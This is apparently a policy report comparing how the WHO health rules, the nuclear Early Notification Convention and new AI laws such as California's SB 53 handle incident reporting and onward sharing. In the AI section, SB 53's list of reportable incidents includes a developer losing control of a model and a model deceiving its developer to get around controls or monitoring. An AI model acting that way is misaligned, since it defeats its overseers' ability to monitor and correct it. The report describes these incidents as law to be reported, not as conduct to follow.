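In the most recent case, Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old employee of the Irkutsk Antiplague Research Institute in Siberia, died of severe pneumonia on 2 October 2026. Media reports said she had caught pneumonic plague at work. According to *Russia's Suspected Plague Incident and the Limits of Disease Reporting* (Think Global Health, 2026), by the Russia specialist Judy Twigg, WHO saw the reports that day, wrote to Russia on 3 October and had an answer on 6 October.

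Russia confirmed the death but did not identify its cause. The Russian authorities said there had been no recent plague in the region and no safety incident in the laboratory, and that tests for dangerous pathogens were negative, according to WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026). Patnaik's *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia* (2026) reports that they also told WHO they had quarantined about 200 contacts, and that WHO pressed for an explanation of "conflicting reports".

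On 7 October Tedros said publicly that WHO had asked about a second employee with unexplained pneumonia. Russia denied that there was a second case. *Second Irkutsk plague case* (Gounder, 2026) found that by then several Russian outlets had deleted their stories, including five posts by the broadcaster REN TV. WHO had already learned of the death, but the deletions made the original claims harder to check.

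In its notice of 10 October, WHO reported no evidence of continuing transmission and said this rested on Russian information. WHO also acknowledged that, without knowing the pathogen, it could not judge whether Russia had monitored the contacts for long enough to rule out every possible cause, as Xinhua noted in *世卫：俄不明原因肺炎事件无持续传播证据* (2026). This public alert was more careful than the one about Wuhan because readers could see which reassurances came from the government and what remained unknown.

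Verification was weak for a reason specific to Russia, where the office that answers WHO's questions belongs to Rospotrebnadzor, the federal agency that owns and runs the Irkutsk institute. WHO was therefore asking the laboratory's owner whether the laboratory had leaked. Countries must share information about a possible international emergency, even one caused by a laboratory accident, so Think Global Health goes slightly too far in arguing that no international instrument obliges Russia to admit a containment failure. But a leak that infected one person and spread no further would probably fall short of that threshold. WHO also cannot inspect the building if Russia maintains that nothing leaked.

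### Did outbreaks come to light faster after 2005?

A few well-known cases cannot show whether the revised Regulations changed ordinary practice. The most useful statistical study, *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016), worked out when each of 347 outbreaks in WHO's Disease Outbreak News started, was discovered and was first reported publicly. Over the whole period, the median time from an outbreak's start was 20 days to discovery, 32 days to the first public report and 49 days to WHO's own notice.

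Kluberg and colleagues then compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the Regulations took effect. Outbreaks were discovered faster afterwards, with an undiscovered outbreak 84% more likely to come to light on any given day. They call this an 84% reduction in delay, but if the daily chance of discovery stays constant during an outbreak, the reduction is a little under half. The speed of public communication did not change significantly, although very long delays became rarer. Cases in which the public waited more than 117 days fell from an average of 2.4 a year to 0.75.

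Even the gain in discovery may have had little to do with the Regulations. When Kluberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with other dividing dates, the improvement was greatest at June 2005, two years before the rules took effect. Governments may have prepared early for rules they had just adopted. SARS had also alarmed health ministries into acting, and signs of more outbreaks were appearing online. A before-and-after comparison without a control group cannot separate these causes.

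In the least democratic quarter of the sample, the median outbreak took 10 days to discover and 32.5 days to become public. In the most democratic quarter, it took 17 days to discover and 23 to become public. The gap between these medians is a crude measure of how long governments stayed silent, and the margins of error are wide, but the pattern is what one would expect if authoritarian governments found outbreaks quickly and then kept quiet about them.

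More recent African figures also suggest that notification has improved less than detection. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* found that the median time to detect an outbreak fell from 14 days in 2017 to 4 days in 2019, while the median time to notification rose from 1 day to 4. The slower notification could reflect reluctance to report, or it could be that officials who catch an outbreak earlier have less evidence at first and need longer to confirm it.

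Unofficial sources tend to be faster than official ones, though the advantage is uneven. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared 322 influenza reports from 2003 to 2009 and found that ProMED was ahead of WHO by about four days on average, but individual cases ranged from 54 days ahead to 37 days behind. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) examined 266 outbreaks of all kinds from 1996 to 2009. Outbreaks became public after a median of 23 days when non-governmental sources announced them first and 33 days when governments did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Governments became significantly faster at announcing outbreaks over those years.

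The usual figure for how often WHO first hears of an outbreak from unofficial sources is 65%, which the WHO officials David Heymann and Guénaël Rodier published in 2001. Mondor and colleagues found only 39%, but they counted how often unofficial sources were the first to tell the public. If a ministry announced an outbreak at home and WHO read about it in a newspaper, they would count the ministry as the source. Both figures are old, and the higher one predates the current Regulations.

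Kluberg's and Mondor's samples both contain only outbreaks that WHO eventually published, so they leave out any outbreak that a government hid successfully. Kluberg and colleagues also excluded laboratory accidents and single cases, so a death like the one in Irkutsk would not have counted.

### The people who send the reports

WHO's access to unofficial information depends on individuals who may have much to lose. Davies argues that the Regulations gave WHO a right to receive reports from people outside government but gave those people no right to send them. WHO struggles to defend its own right when a government objects, and it cannot protect the informant.

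Her main example is Ali Mohamed Zaki, an Egyptian microbiologist at a hospital in Jeddah. In June 2012 he could not identify the virus in a patient with severe respiratory disease. He sent one sample to the Saudi health ministry, which did not follow it up, and another to a laboratory in Rotterdam. In September the Dutch laboratory found a new coronavirus, which causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). Zaki told the Saudi government and ProMED on the same day, because the pilgrimage to Mecca was approaching and he did not trust the government to share the news quickly. His message helped doctors in Britain identify an infected patient that month. The Saudi government dismissed him and revoked his visa, and he had to return to Egypt. In 2014, when health workers claimed on social media that officials had concealed cases, the health ministry warned that they could go to prison for disclosing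 information about outbreaks.

WHO offered Zaki little public support. Davies criticises a remark by Margaret Chan, then Director-General, who urged governments to instruct their scientists "because you're the boss". Chan was complaining mainly about foreign laboratories claiming patents on the virus, not about whistleblowers, but a Saudi doctor might well have taken the remark as a warning.

A promise of confidentiality from WHO would not have saved Zaki's job, since he chose to post publicly under his own name, but it might help someone who writes to WHO privately. Davies accepts that acting on such a report can put the person who sent it in more danger, and that governments may react to WHO's use of unofficial sources by tightening control over health workers. She proposes that WHO work with the UN's human rights office on clear guidelines for handling these reports, and that emergency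 committees remind governments of their human rights obligations. She does not ask WHO to monitor human rights itself, which she considers outside its mandate. In her summary of the argument, *Is there a right to report a disease outbreak?* (Oxford University Press, 2017), she adds that protecting informants could make the public more willing to trust what it hears about an outbreak.

With guidelines, a frightened doctor would at least know what WHO will do with a message, but guidelines would not stop a government prepared to imprison health workers. An informant outside the country, or an organisation such as MSF with staff in many countries, is much harder to silence.

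### Does WHO have to stay on good terms?

WHO usually defends itself by saying that it needs the affected government's cooperation. It cannot enter a country, take samples or trace contacts without permission, and a minister it has humiliated may stop answering its calls. Davies concedes that there is no easy alternative when a state's cooperation is vital. The Associated Press obtained recordings of internal WHO meetings from January 2020 that show the same reasoning. Officials complained in private that China was giving them too little data, while WHO praised China in public, apparently to get more.

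The record gives this defence limited support. China did admit an international team in February 2020, and the team's report gave other countries valuable early data on the disease. But WHO's praise had not produced prompt information in January, when it would have helped most. WHO had been blunter during SARS, when it publicly rebuked the Chinese government for withholding information about the extent of the outbreak. In April 2003 China dismissed its health minister and began to report far more cases, though domestic anger and foreign pressure also pushed it to do so. In 2025 Tanzania received Tedros less than a week after WHO had published the cases that Tanzania disputed.

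A government's cooperation is most valuable to WHO once an outbreak is known and experts need access to patients. Before that, a government that is hiding an outbreak is barely cooperating, so WHO has little to lose. Keeping good relations may be a reason for WHO to be polite, but it does not justify repeating a government's reassurances as if WHO had checked them.

### Travel bans after Omicron

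Other governments may punish a government that reports promptly. In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified a heavily mutated variant of the Covid-19 virus, later named Omicron. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries that evening. The United States and the European Union followed, and by 28 November WHO had counted 56 countries with travel measures aimed at the variant.

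The travel bans followed reports of Omicron more closely than its actual spread. The American ban covered eight countries, including some that had not yet found a case. Dutch scientists soon found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it, but the United States did not ban travellers from the Netherlands. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Southern Africa lost visitors at the start of its summer tourist season, and the South African scientist Tulio de Oliveira warned that cancelled flights could leave laboratories short of the chemicals they needed to track the variant. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, by which time Omicron was spreading widely in both countries.

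Governments that impose travel bans can argue that alerts exist so that other countries can protect themselves. A minister who hears of a dangerous new variant will find it hard to leave the airports open, and delaying its arrival by a few days can help hospitals prepare. But the country that raised the alarm bears the losses from the ban and receives no compensation under the Regulations.

Outbreaks had led to large economic losses before Omicron. Peru lost more than 700 million dollars in trade and tourism after it reported cholera in 1991, and India lost more than 1.5 billion after an outbreak of plague in 1994. It is harder to establish whether such losses make governments less likely to report the next outbreak. The fall in African meningitis reporting under the Saudi pilgrim rule suggests that they do, but the evidence is not firm.

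For Omicron, the evidence is mostly warnings from officials and scientists. South African researchers continued to report their findings publicly, including two further variants, BA.4 and BA.5, in April 2022. But many of those researchers work at universities and routinely publish their sequences. A health ministry that controls its country's only laboratory could respond to what happened to South Africa by keeping its next discovery secret, and nobody outside might know.

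## What does the nuclear notification convention make public, and has it worked?

The Early Notification Convention makes nothing public. It requires a government to tell other governments and the IAEA about certain nuclear accidents, and the IAEA to pass the information on to other governments. The public has to rely on national authorities, whatever the IAEA chooses to publish, and radiation monitors in other countries. The system has produced information quickly when the government concerned wanted to cooperate, and very little otherwise.

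### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 01:23 on Saturday 26 April 1986. Gorbachev, the Soviet leader at the time, recalls being told at 05:00 that there had been an accident and a fire but that the reactor was intact. He writes that the authorities did not realise until that evening that it had exploded. This may explain why they said nothing on Saturday, but not why they stayed silent on Sunday and Monday.

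Radiation began to rise at some Swedish measuring stations on the Sunday. The first alarm came on Monday at Forsmark, a nuclear plant on Sweden's east coast, just before 7 a.m. according to the Kyiv Post. *Chernobyl* (1986), by the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection, gives an hour-by-hour account. Monitors at the gate went off as employees left after crossing open ground. The managers found nothing wrong inside the reactor buildings, but they evacuated everyone they could spare and told the local radio station. The institute heard about the alarm at about 10 a.m. and soon learned that a research centre 200 km down the coast also had abnormal readings.

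Sweden narrowed down the source using a network of sensitive air samplers, which its defence research institute ran to check compliance with nuclear test bans. At 12:15 the institute heard of a presumed leak at Forsmark and analysed a filter from its Stockholm station. The proportions of different radioactive substances showed that a reactor had failed. Weather data showed that the air had come from the Soviet Union, which ruled out every Swedish reactor. By about 13:00 the institute had a list of five possible sites, including Chernobyl.

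When Scandinavian officials asked Moscow for an explanation, Soviet officials insisted for six hours that nothing had happened, Time reported. At 9 p.m. in Moscow, almost 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader read a four-sentence statement. It said that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that the victims were getting help and that the government had set up a commission. It did not say when the accident had happened or mention any escape of radiation. The Soviet Union had never before acknowledged a nuclear accident, according to UPI (1986).

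Sweden took about three hours to work out that a reactor had failed in the Soviet Union, but it could not tell which of the five sites was responsible, what was still burning or how much more radioactive material would be released. Only the Soviet government could supply those facts. The new treaty was meant to make governments share such information.

According to the IAEA's *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in nuclear safety and radiological protection* (1986), experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on the convention's text by 15 August. The IAEA's members adopted it on 26 September, and it took effect on 27 October. In the IAEA record of the September session, a delegate complained that the delay over Chernobyl had made it harder for governments to protect their people, but acknowledged that the Soviet delegation had since provided a great deal of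 information. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's status page, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations. North Korea sent experts to the drafting but is not on the list.

### Which accidents count

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) has 17 articles, and the first five contain almost everything that matters for an alert.

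A state must report an accident that meets three conditions in Article 1. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape, and the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The list covers reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, and radioactive isotopes used in farming, industry, medicine, research or spacecraft.

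The convention does not define "significance" by any dose or quantity, and the government whose plant has failed is the first to judge whether a release is significant. It should not wait for a release to happen, because a likely release is enough to require notification. Article 1 does not cover an accident that contaminates only the country where it happens, however severe, or a near miss in which a release never became likely.

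The convention covers military accidents only partly. Article 1 applies to any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including one in a naval submarine, but it does not list nuclear weapons or weapons tests. The drafters disagreed about the scope of Article 1, and their chairman passed the rival proposals on to the IAEA's board along with the agreed text. Under Article 3, states "may" report other nuclear accidents to limit the harm. The five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have said that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

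### What the state sends, and who gets it

Under Article 2, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, the countries that the accident affects or may affect. The notice gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The convention sets no deadline in hours, so a government has more room to dispute whether it was late than it would under the health rules, which set a 24-hour limit.

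The state must then promptly send the details its neighbours need to protect themselves. Article 5 lists them:

- the facility involved, the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop;
- the quantity, composition and height of the release, as far as practicable;
- weather and water conditions, current and forecast;
- the results of environmental monitoring;
- the protective measures taken or planned outside the site.

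The state need only provide the information it has at the time, but it must add to it as the emergency develops. For Sweden in 1986, the most useful items would have been the height of the release and the weather forecast, which help predict where the cloud will go next.

Under Article 4, the IAEA must immediately inform every party, every IAEA member, any other country at risk and the relevant international organisations that it has received a notification. It must give the later details to any member or party that asks for them. The IAEA may not withhold a notification and does not need the sender's consent to circulate it. In this respect the nuclear rules are more open than the health rules, which often restrict what WHO may pass on.

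Article 5(3) allows recipients to use the detailed information "without restriction", except where the state has provided it in confidence. The exception does not cover the first notification, so a state cannot use it to keep other governments from learning that an accident has happened. Recipients may publish details that were not given in confidence, such as a neighbour's monitoring data, but the article does not require them to.

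### What the convention leaves out

The convention requires that states, the IAEA and other international organisations be informed, but no article obliges the state or the IAEA to tell the public anything. The convention also does not let the IAEA act on unofficial sources, whereas the health rules let WHO do so. It relies on the state to report and has no procedure for when the state does not.

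The gap is clearest in Article 6, which requires a state already providing information under Article 2 to respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, when an affected country asks for more. A government that has sent nothing can argue that this duty does not apply to it, and the convention gives the IAEA no right to demand a reply within a day or to send inspectors.

The formal remedy for a breach is stronger than in health. If a year of talks fails to settle a dispute, a party can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. However, states can opt out of this when they join, and a judgment several years later would come too late to guide protective measures such as bringing cows indoors.

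The convention does not prohibit the IAEA from asking questions, collecting measurements or holding press conferences, and the IAEA does all three.

### Where publicity comes from

Some of the duty to inform people comes from national and regional law. A 2013 EU directive, for example, requires member states to inform people affected by a radiation emergency, without delay, about what has happened and what they should do. It protects people inside the EU, but governments elsewhere may have no comparable duty.

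The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is the best-known public signal. The IAEA and the NEA introduced it in 1990 so that journalists and the public could compare events. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is rated 7, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States is rated 5. Unlike the convention, INES also covers near misses, in which safety systems are lost but no radioactivity escapes. For example, a 1989 fire at the Vandellós plant in Spain was rated 3 although it released no radioactivity.

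Countries rate their own events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), and taking part is voluntary. They are supposed to send the IAEA a rating for anything at level 2 or above within 24 hours if possible, and the IAEA puts these reports on a public page. The IAEA can advise on how to apply the scale but does not overrule a national rating, so an INES rating published in the first days of an accident is the affected government's own assessment.

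The IAEA's confidential channel is a separate, password-protected site called the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), where governments post urgent notifications and follow-up messages. IAEA's *USIE 20 Years of 24/7 Secure Nuclear and Radiological Emergency Communication* reports more than 1,400 users from over 150 countries and 19 international organisations. All are officials designated by their governments or organisations, and what each can see depends on their role. World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications* reports that the IAEA launched the site in June 2011. USIE merged an older site for emergency notifications with the one that carried INES ratings, so state-only alerts and the information used for public ones now pass through the same system.

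The response to a 2024 earthquake in Japan used both channels. The magnitude 7.6 quake struck Ishikawa on 1 January. According to Energy Jobline, the IAEA learned through USIE just over an hour later that the earthquake might have affected six nuclear plants. Japan later reported that all its plants were operating normally. Other governments received that update within seconds of its appearing on USIE, and the IAEA reassured the public through social media. Japan probably had no duty to report any of this, because no radioactive material had escaped or was likely to.

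Foreign radiation monitors are the only way a nuclear accident can become public without the affected state's cooperation. Many countries now run monitors, and the European Commission publishes near real-time readings from several thousand stations. Some networks, such as the test-ban organisation's, share less of their data publicly.

### Fukushima and the INES ratings

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant was the largest test of the system so far. The earthquake struck at 05:46 UTC on 11 March 2011. The IAEA (2011) gives the times of its own response in *IAEA Activities in Response to the Fukushima Accident*:

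| Time (UTC) | Step |
|---|---|
| 06:42 | The IAEA's seismic centre warns of possible damage at four nuclear plants |
| 07:21 | The IAEA reaches Japan's official contact point |
| 08:06 | First message to governments on the restricted site |
| 08:30 | First public press statement |
| 20:02 | First full status report to governments |

The public statement came just 24 minutes after the alert that went only to states. The IAEA's own earthquake specialists had raised the alarm, and its duty staff then contacted Tokyo without waiting for Japan to notify the agency. The convention gives the IAEA no explicit power to start an inquiry this way, but nobody objected.

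Fukushima was the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl, but Japan reported it under the voluntary Article 3 rather than the compulsory procedure that governments had created because of Chernobyl. This made little difference to the flow of messages, as Japan had sent more than 950 by the time of the IAEA's report. *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*, an AFP story from that June, said that Japan had failed to implement the IAEA's emergency convention, but this seems to refer to a companion treaty on asking for help, which Japan had not invoked.

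The ratings were much slower than the messages. Japan's nuclear regulator provisionally rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March. By 15 March its French counterpart was saying publicly that it looked like level 6. Japan raised its own rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the maximum, on 12 April, a month after the first explosion. Level 7 begins at a release equivalent to several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131, and the regulator's estimate by then was 370,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a terabecquerel is a trillion of them.)

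Much of the delay can be explained innocently. The top ratings depend on the total release, which nobody could measure directly while the plant had no power and the reactors were still leaking. But most of the radioactivity had escaped in March, while the official rating was 4 or 5. INES can be used afterwards to describe how bad an accident was, but it didn't help a family 40 km from the plant decide whether to leave.

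Information that might have helped such a family stayed on the restricted site. In late March, international agencies asked governments what they were advising their citizens in Japan. NEA News reports that 28 countries told them to follow the Japanese authorities, while 12 told them to leave an 80 km zone around the plant. Japan's own evacuation zone had a radius of 20 km. While the survey was under way, someone asked for permission to publish it, but the participating authorities did not support the request, saying the competent authorities needed to analyze the information first. Some of the advice was public anyway, since the United States had openly announced its 80 km recommendation, but the survey showed how many other governments had reached the same view.

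### The wider role agreed after Fukushima

During the accident, the IAEA's official task was to pass on "authenticated and verified" information. According to its report on the accident, the agency authenticated a message by confirming that an official contact point had sent it, and verified it by checking that it was clear, consistent and understood. Neither step tested whether the content was true. Verification under the health rules is more demanding because it concerns the event itself.

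In practice the IAEA went further as the weeks passed. It sent four teams to take their own radiation measurements between 18 March and 18 April, and published colour-coded tables giving its own assessment of each reactor, with red for severe conditions. It did not receive official monitoring results from any country other than Japan until 22 March, eleven days after the earthquake.

In September 2011 the IAEA's members approved an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, which formally gave the secretariat the job of analysing the available information during an emergency and setting out how the accident might develop. The secretariat must share the results with governments, international organisations and the general public. This is the closest the IAEA system comes to an instruction to issue public alerts.

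The plan gives the IAEA a mandate to assess and publish, but it did not amend the convention. It gives the IAEA no right to enter a plant, and the state with the accident has no new duty to hand over data. An assessment still depends heavily on what that state sends. If it sends nothing, the IAEA can model the weather and collect readings from neighbouring countries, much as Sweden did in 1986.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

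At the end of September 2017, stations across Europe began to detect ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not normally occur in the air. ASN's *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* reports detections in at least fourteen European countries. The French institute IRSN published several notices about the detections online. The IAEA asked all its members for measurements and collected about 400. The highest, from Romania, was 0.15 becquerels per cubic metre.

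No government said it had lost any ruthenium. On 13 October the IAEA shared the measurements with its members in confidence, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group that accuses the agency of refusing to publish them. Safecast, a volunteer group that maps radiation, quotes the IAEA's report as saying that "no specific event or location" had been identified from the data and the information from member states. The report contained almost no data from the part of Russia that IRSN would soon name as the likely source. One sample from Yekaterinburg, not far from the Mayak nuclear complex in the Urals, showed no ruthenium.

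In November IRSN named the region between the Volga and the Urals as the likely origin. On 21 November Russia confirmed high readings at two stations within 100 km of Mayak but denied an accident. The IAEA then released some data. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, lists an IAEA document, free for public use, on the state of measurements at 24 November, six weeks after the confidential one.

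A Moscow nuclear safety institute convened an international commission, which reached no joint conclusion about the source. ENSREG regretted this and in July 2018 stood by its own analysis of where the ruthenium had probably come from. The strongest evidence came a year later in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019), a study led by Olivier Masson of IRSN. It used 1,100 air measurements and 200 measurements of fallout on the ground, from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Masson's team concluded that the release came from a plant that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak, and ruled out a crashed satellite and a source in Romania. According to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019), the suspected cause was a failed attempt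 to make a radioactive source for a physics experiment.

Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Mayak, continued to say that there had been "no reportable events" at its plants and that inspectors had found no trace of an accident, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*.

Rosatom's wording may matter legally. Article 1 covers only releases that "could" have safety significance for another country, and Physics Today notes that the concentrations were too low to endanger the public. If the cloud had no such significance, Russia could have had an accident without a duty to report it. The word "could" weakens that argument, because nobody at the plant could have known on the first day how thinly the wind would spread the release. IRSN put the release at 100 to 300 terabecquerels and said an accident on that scale in France would have required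 protective measures for several kilometres around the site. People in the Urals may have needed a warning, but they received none through the convention or from foreign monitors.

### Nyonoksa, 2019

The Russian rocket accident of 8 August 2019 was an explosion at the Nyonoksa missile range on the White Sea that killed at least five people. Radiation stations stopped sending data to the test-ban organisation afterwards. The city of Severodvinsk, about 30 km away, announced on its website that radiation had risen briefly, then deleted the announcement. Two days after the accident, Rosatom said its staff had been working on an "isotope power source" for a liquid-fuelled engine. American officials later attributed the explosion to a nuclear reaction during the recovery of a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed.

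Other countries could confirm an explosion but could say little about the radiation. Seismic and infrasound stations in the test-ban network registered an event at the time and place of the accident. Norway found a trace of radioactive iodine near its Russian border but could not link it to the accident, because it detects such traces several times a year.

The most informative readings came from Russia's own weather agency, which reported on 26 August that local samples contained short-lived isotopes of strontium, barium and lanthanum. These suggested to outside experts that a reactor had been running. Article 1 of the convention covers reactors wherever they are located, but not isotope batteries for missiles. Even if a reactor was involved, Russia could argue that too little radioactive material had crossed the border to concern other countries. It could still have reported voluntarily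 under Article 3.

### Ukraine and Iran

The IAEA has been far more public about nuclear sites in war zones. It began publishing numbered updates on Ukraine in February 2022, when Russia invaded, and had issued more than 300 by the end of 2025. At first it relied on Ukraine's regulator for information. Since September 2022 it has also kept staff at the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces occupy, and since early 2023 at Ukraine's other nuclear plants.

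The IAEA can publish more about a nuclear site when it has staff there. When a drone hit the shelter over the destroyed Chernobyl reactor on 14 February 2025, IAEA staff at the site heard the explosion, and Director General Rafael Grossi announced the strike the same morning, saying that radiation levels were normal. That December the IAEA reported that the shelter could no longer reliably confine radioactive material. It also gave regular updates when the Zaporizhzhia plant lost all outside power for a month from 23 September 2025, and in January 2026 it announced that Chernobyl had lost its outside power. None of these events released significant radiation, so the convention probably didn't require anyone to report them. The IAEA's staff work in Ukraine with the government's agreement, and the agency usually avoids saying who carried out an attack.

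The IAEA had inspectors in Iran for a different reason, to check that Iran was not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Israel attacked the enrichment plant at Natanz on 13 June 2025, and the IAEA reported the same day, citing the Iranian authorities, that radiation levels outside the plant had not risen. The agency also used satellite images, so it did not depend entirely on Iran for information. On 16 June Grossi told the IAEA's board that there was no sign of a direct attack on the underground halls at Natanz, but the agency publicly corrected this the next day because new images indicated direct hits. After American strikes on three sites on 22 June, the agency said it had no reports of increased radiation outside them.

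Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July, and the agency's inspectors left within days. The IAEA could still see a crater or a collapsed tunnel entrance in satellite images, but it could not tell from them whether uranium compounds had leaked inside.

### Does it matter that states rarely invoke the convention?

The compulsory part of the convention has hardly been used. Japan reported Fukushima under the voluntary article, and Russia reported neither the ruthenium release nor the Nyonoksa explosion. This is weak evidence that the convention has failed, because few accidents since 1986 have threatened another country with a significant dose of radiation.

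Defenders have a better reply: monitors have made concealment pointless. Comparing Mayak with Chernobyl supports them. In 1957 a waste tank exploded at Mayak and contaminated a long strip of the Urals. Most of the fallout landed inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989. At Chernobyl the wind blew fallout towards Scandinavia, and the government admitted the accident in less than three days. A government that expects its neighbours to find out within days gains little by waiting and loses any chance to describe the accident first.

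The likelihood of detection abroad gives a state reason to report a large accident at a power reactor, which sends a recognisable mixture of substances across several borders. That reason is weaker for a smaller release. In 2017 hundreds of measurements pointed to one region of Russia, but Russia has still not admitted an accident or, as far as anyone knows, faced serious consequences for its denial. Other governments may also keep what they know secret. American intelligence had reports of the 1957 explosion in the Soviet Union by about 1960 but did not release them, and the public evidence came mainly from Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet scientist, in 1976.

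Distance is the other limit on foreign monitoring. A monitor abroad detects radiation only after the wind has carried it there, and by then people near the plant have already breathed it. Pripyat, where nearly 50,000 people lived about 3 km from the Chernobyl reactor, did not begin to evacuate until the afternoon of 27 April, some 36 hours after the explosion. The alarm at Forsmark came most of a day after the evacuation began.

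## Where do confidential AI incident reports go, and may they leave the country?

An AI developer's confidential incident report goes to the authority named in local law. In California that is an emergency office, in New York a financial regulator, in the EU the European Commission or a national authority, and in China usually a cyberspace office. None of these laws appears to require the authority to notify a foreign government or an international body. EU law comes closest. Under it, some reports pass between member states, and officials may share confidential information with regulators in other countries.

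| Law | Start date | Reportable event | Deadline | First recipient | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services (24-hour reports: any appropriate authority) | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Department of Financial Services | Annual public reports from 2028 |
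| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office | National authorities; foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026 in the original text | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | Authority in the member state where it happened | Commission and other member states; foreign regulators as above |
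| Cybersecurity incident measures (China) | November 2025 | Cybersecurity incident above the lowest grade | 1 to 4 hours | Usually the provincial cyberspace office | Higher authorities in China |

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report any critical safety incident, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits to four kinds of event:

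- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

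A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. If a developer loses control of a model and nobody is hurt, the near miss is reportable only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the last item describes.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If people are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A large developer that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million. The report can contain very little detail. Cal OES's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A foreign government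 that obtained such a report might learn little it could act on.

The public cannot obtain the reports through California's records law because, according to the Legislature, disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the state's attorney general may send reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Even these officials may receive copies with the trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information, which can reveal trends but may arrive months after an incident, too late to serve as a warning.

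The list of permitted recipients includes no foreign government or international body, and it may not include the authorities of other American states. SB 53 does not expressly forbid Cal OES to send a report abroad, and exempting reports from records requests does not ban voluntary disclosure, but officials will probably keep to the list. A report is more likely to leave the country through Washington, because SB 53 puts no conditions on what the federal government does with its copy. The developer can also write to a foreign government directly, since the secrecy rule covers the state's records and not what the company knows.

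SB 53 gives Cal OES a weak version of WHO's powers. The office can use unofficial sources, because members of the public can also report incidents. But it must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public, and the law sets no deadline for a company to answer questions about the public reports.

A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The new protections do not mention reports to foreign governments, international bodies or journalists. An engineer in San Francisco who emailed a safety institute in London would have to rely on whatever other law applied, much as the doctor who reported MERS had no protection when he went outside official channels.

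New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses largely the same concepts as California's law, with shorter deadlines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish annual AI safety reports from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the public will also be able to report incidents and that the form will ask for the same kind of information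 as California's.

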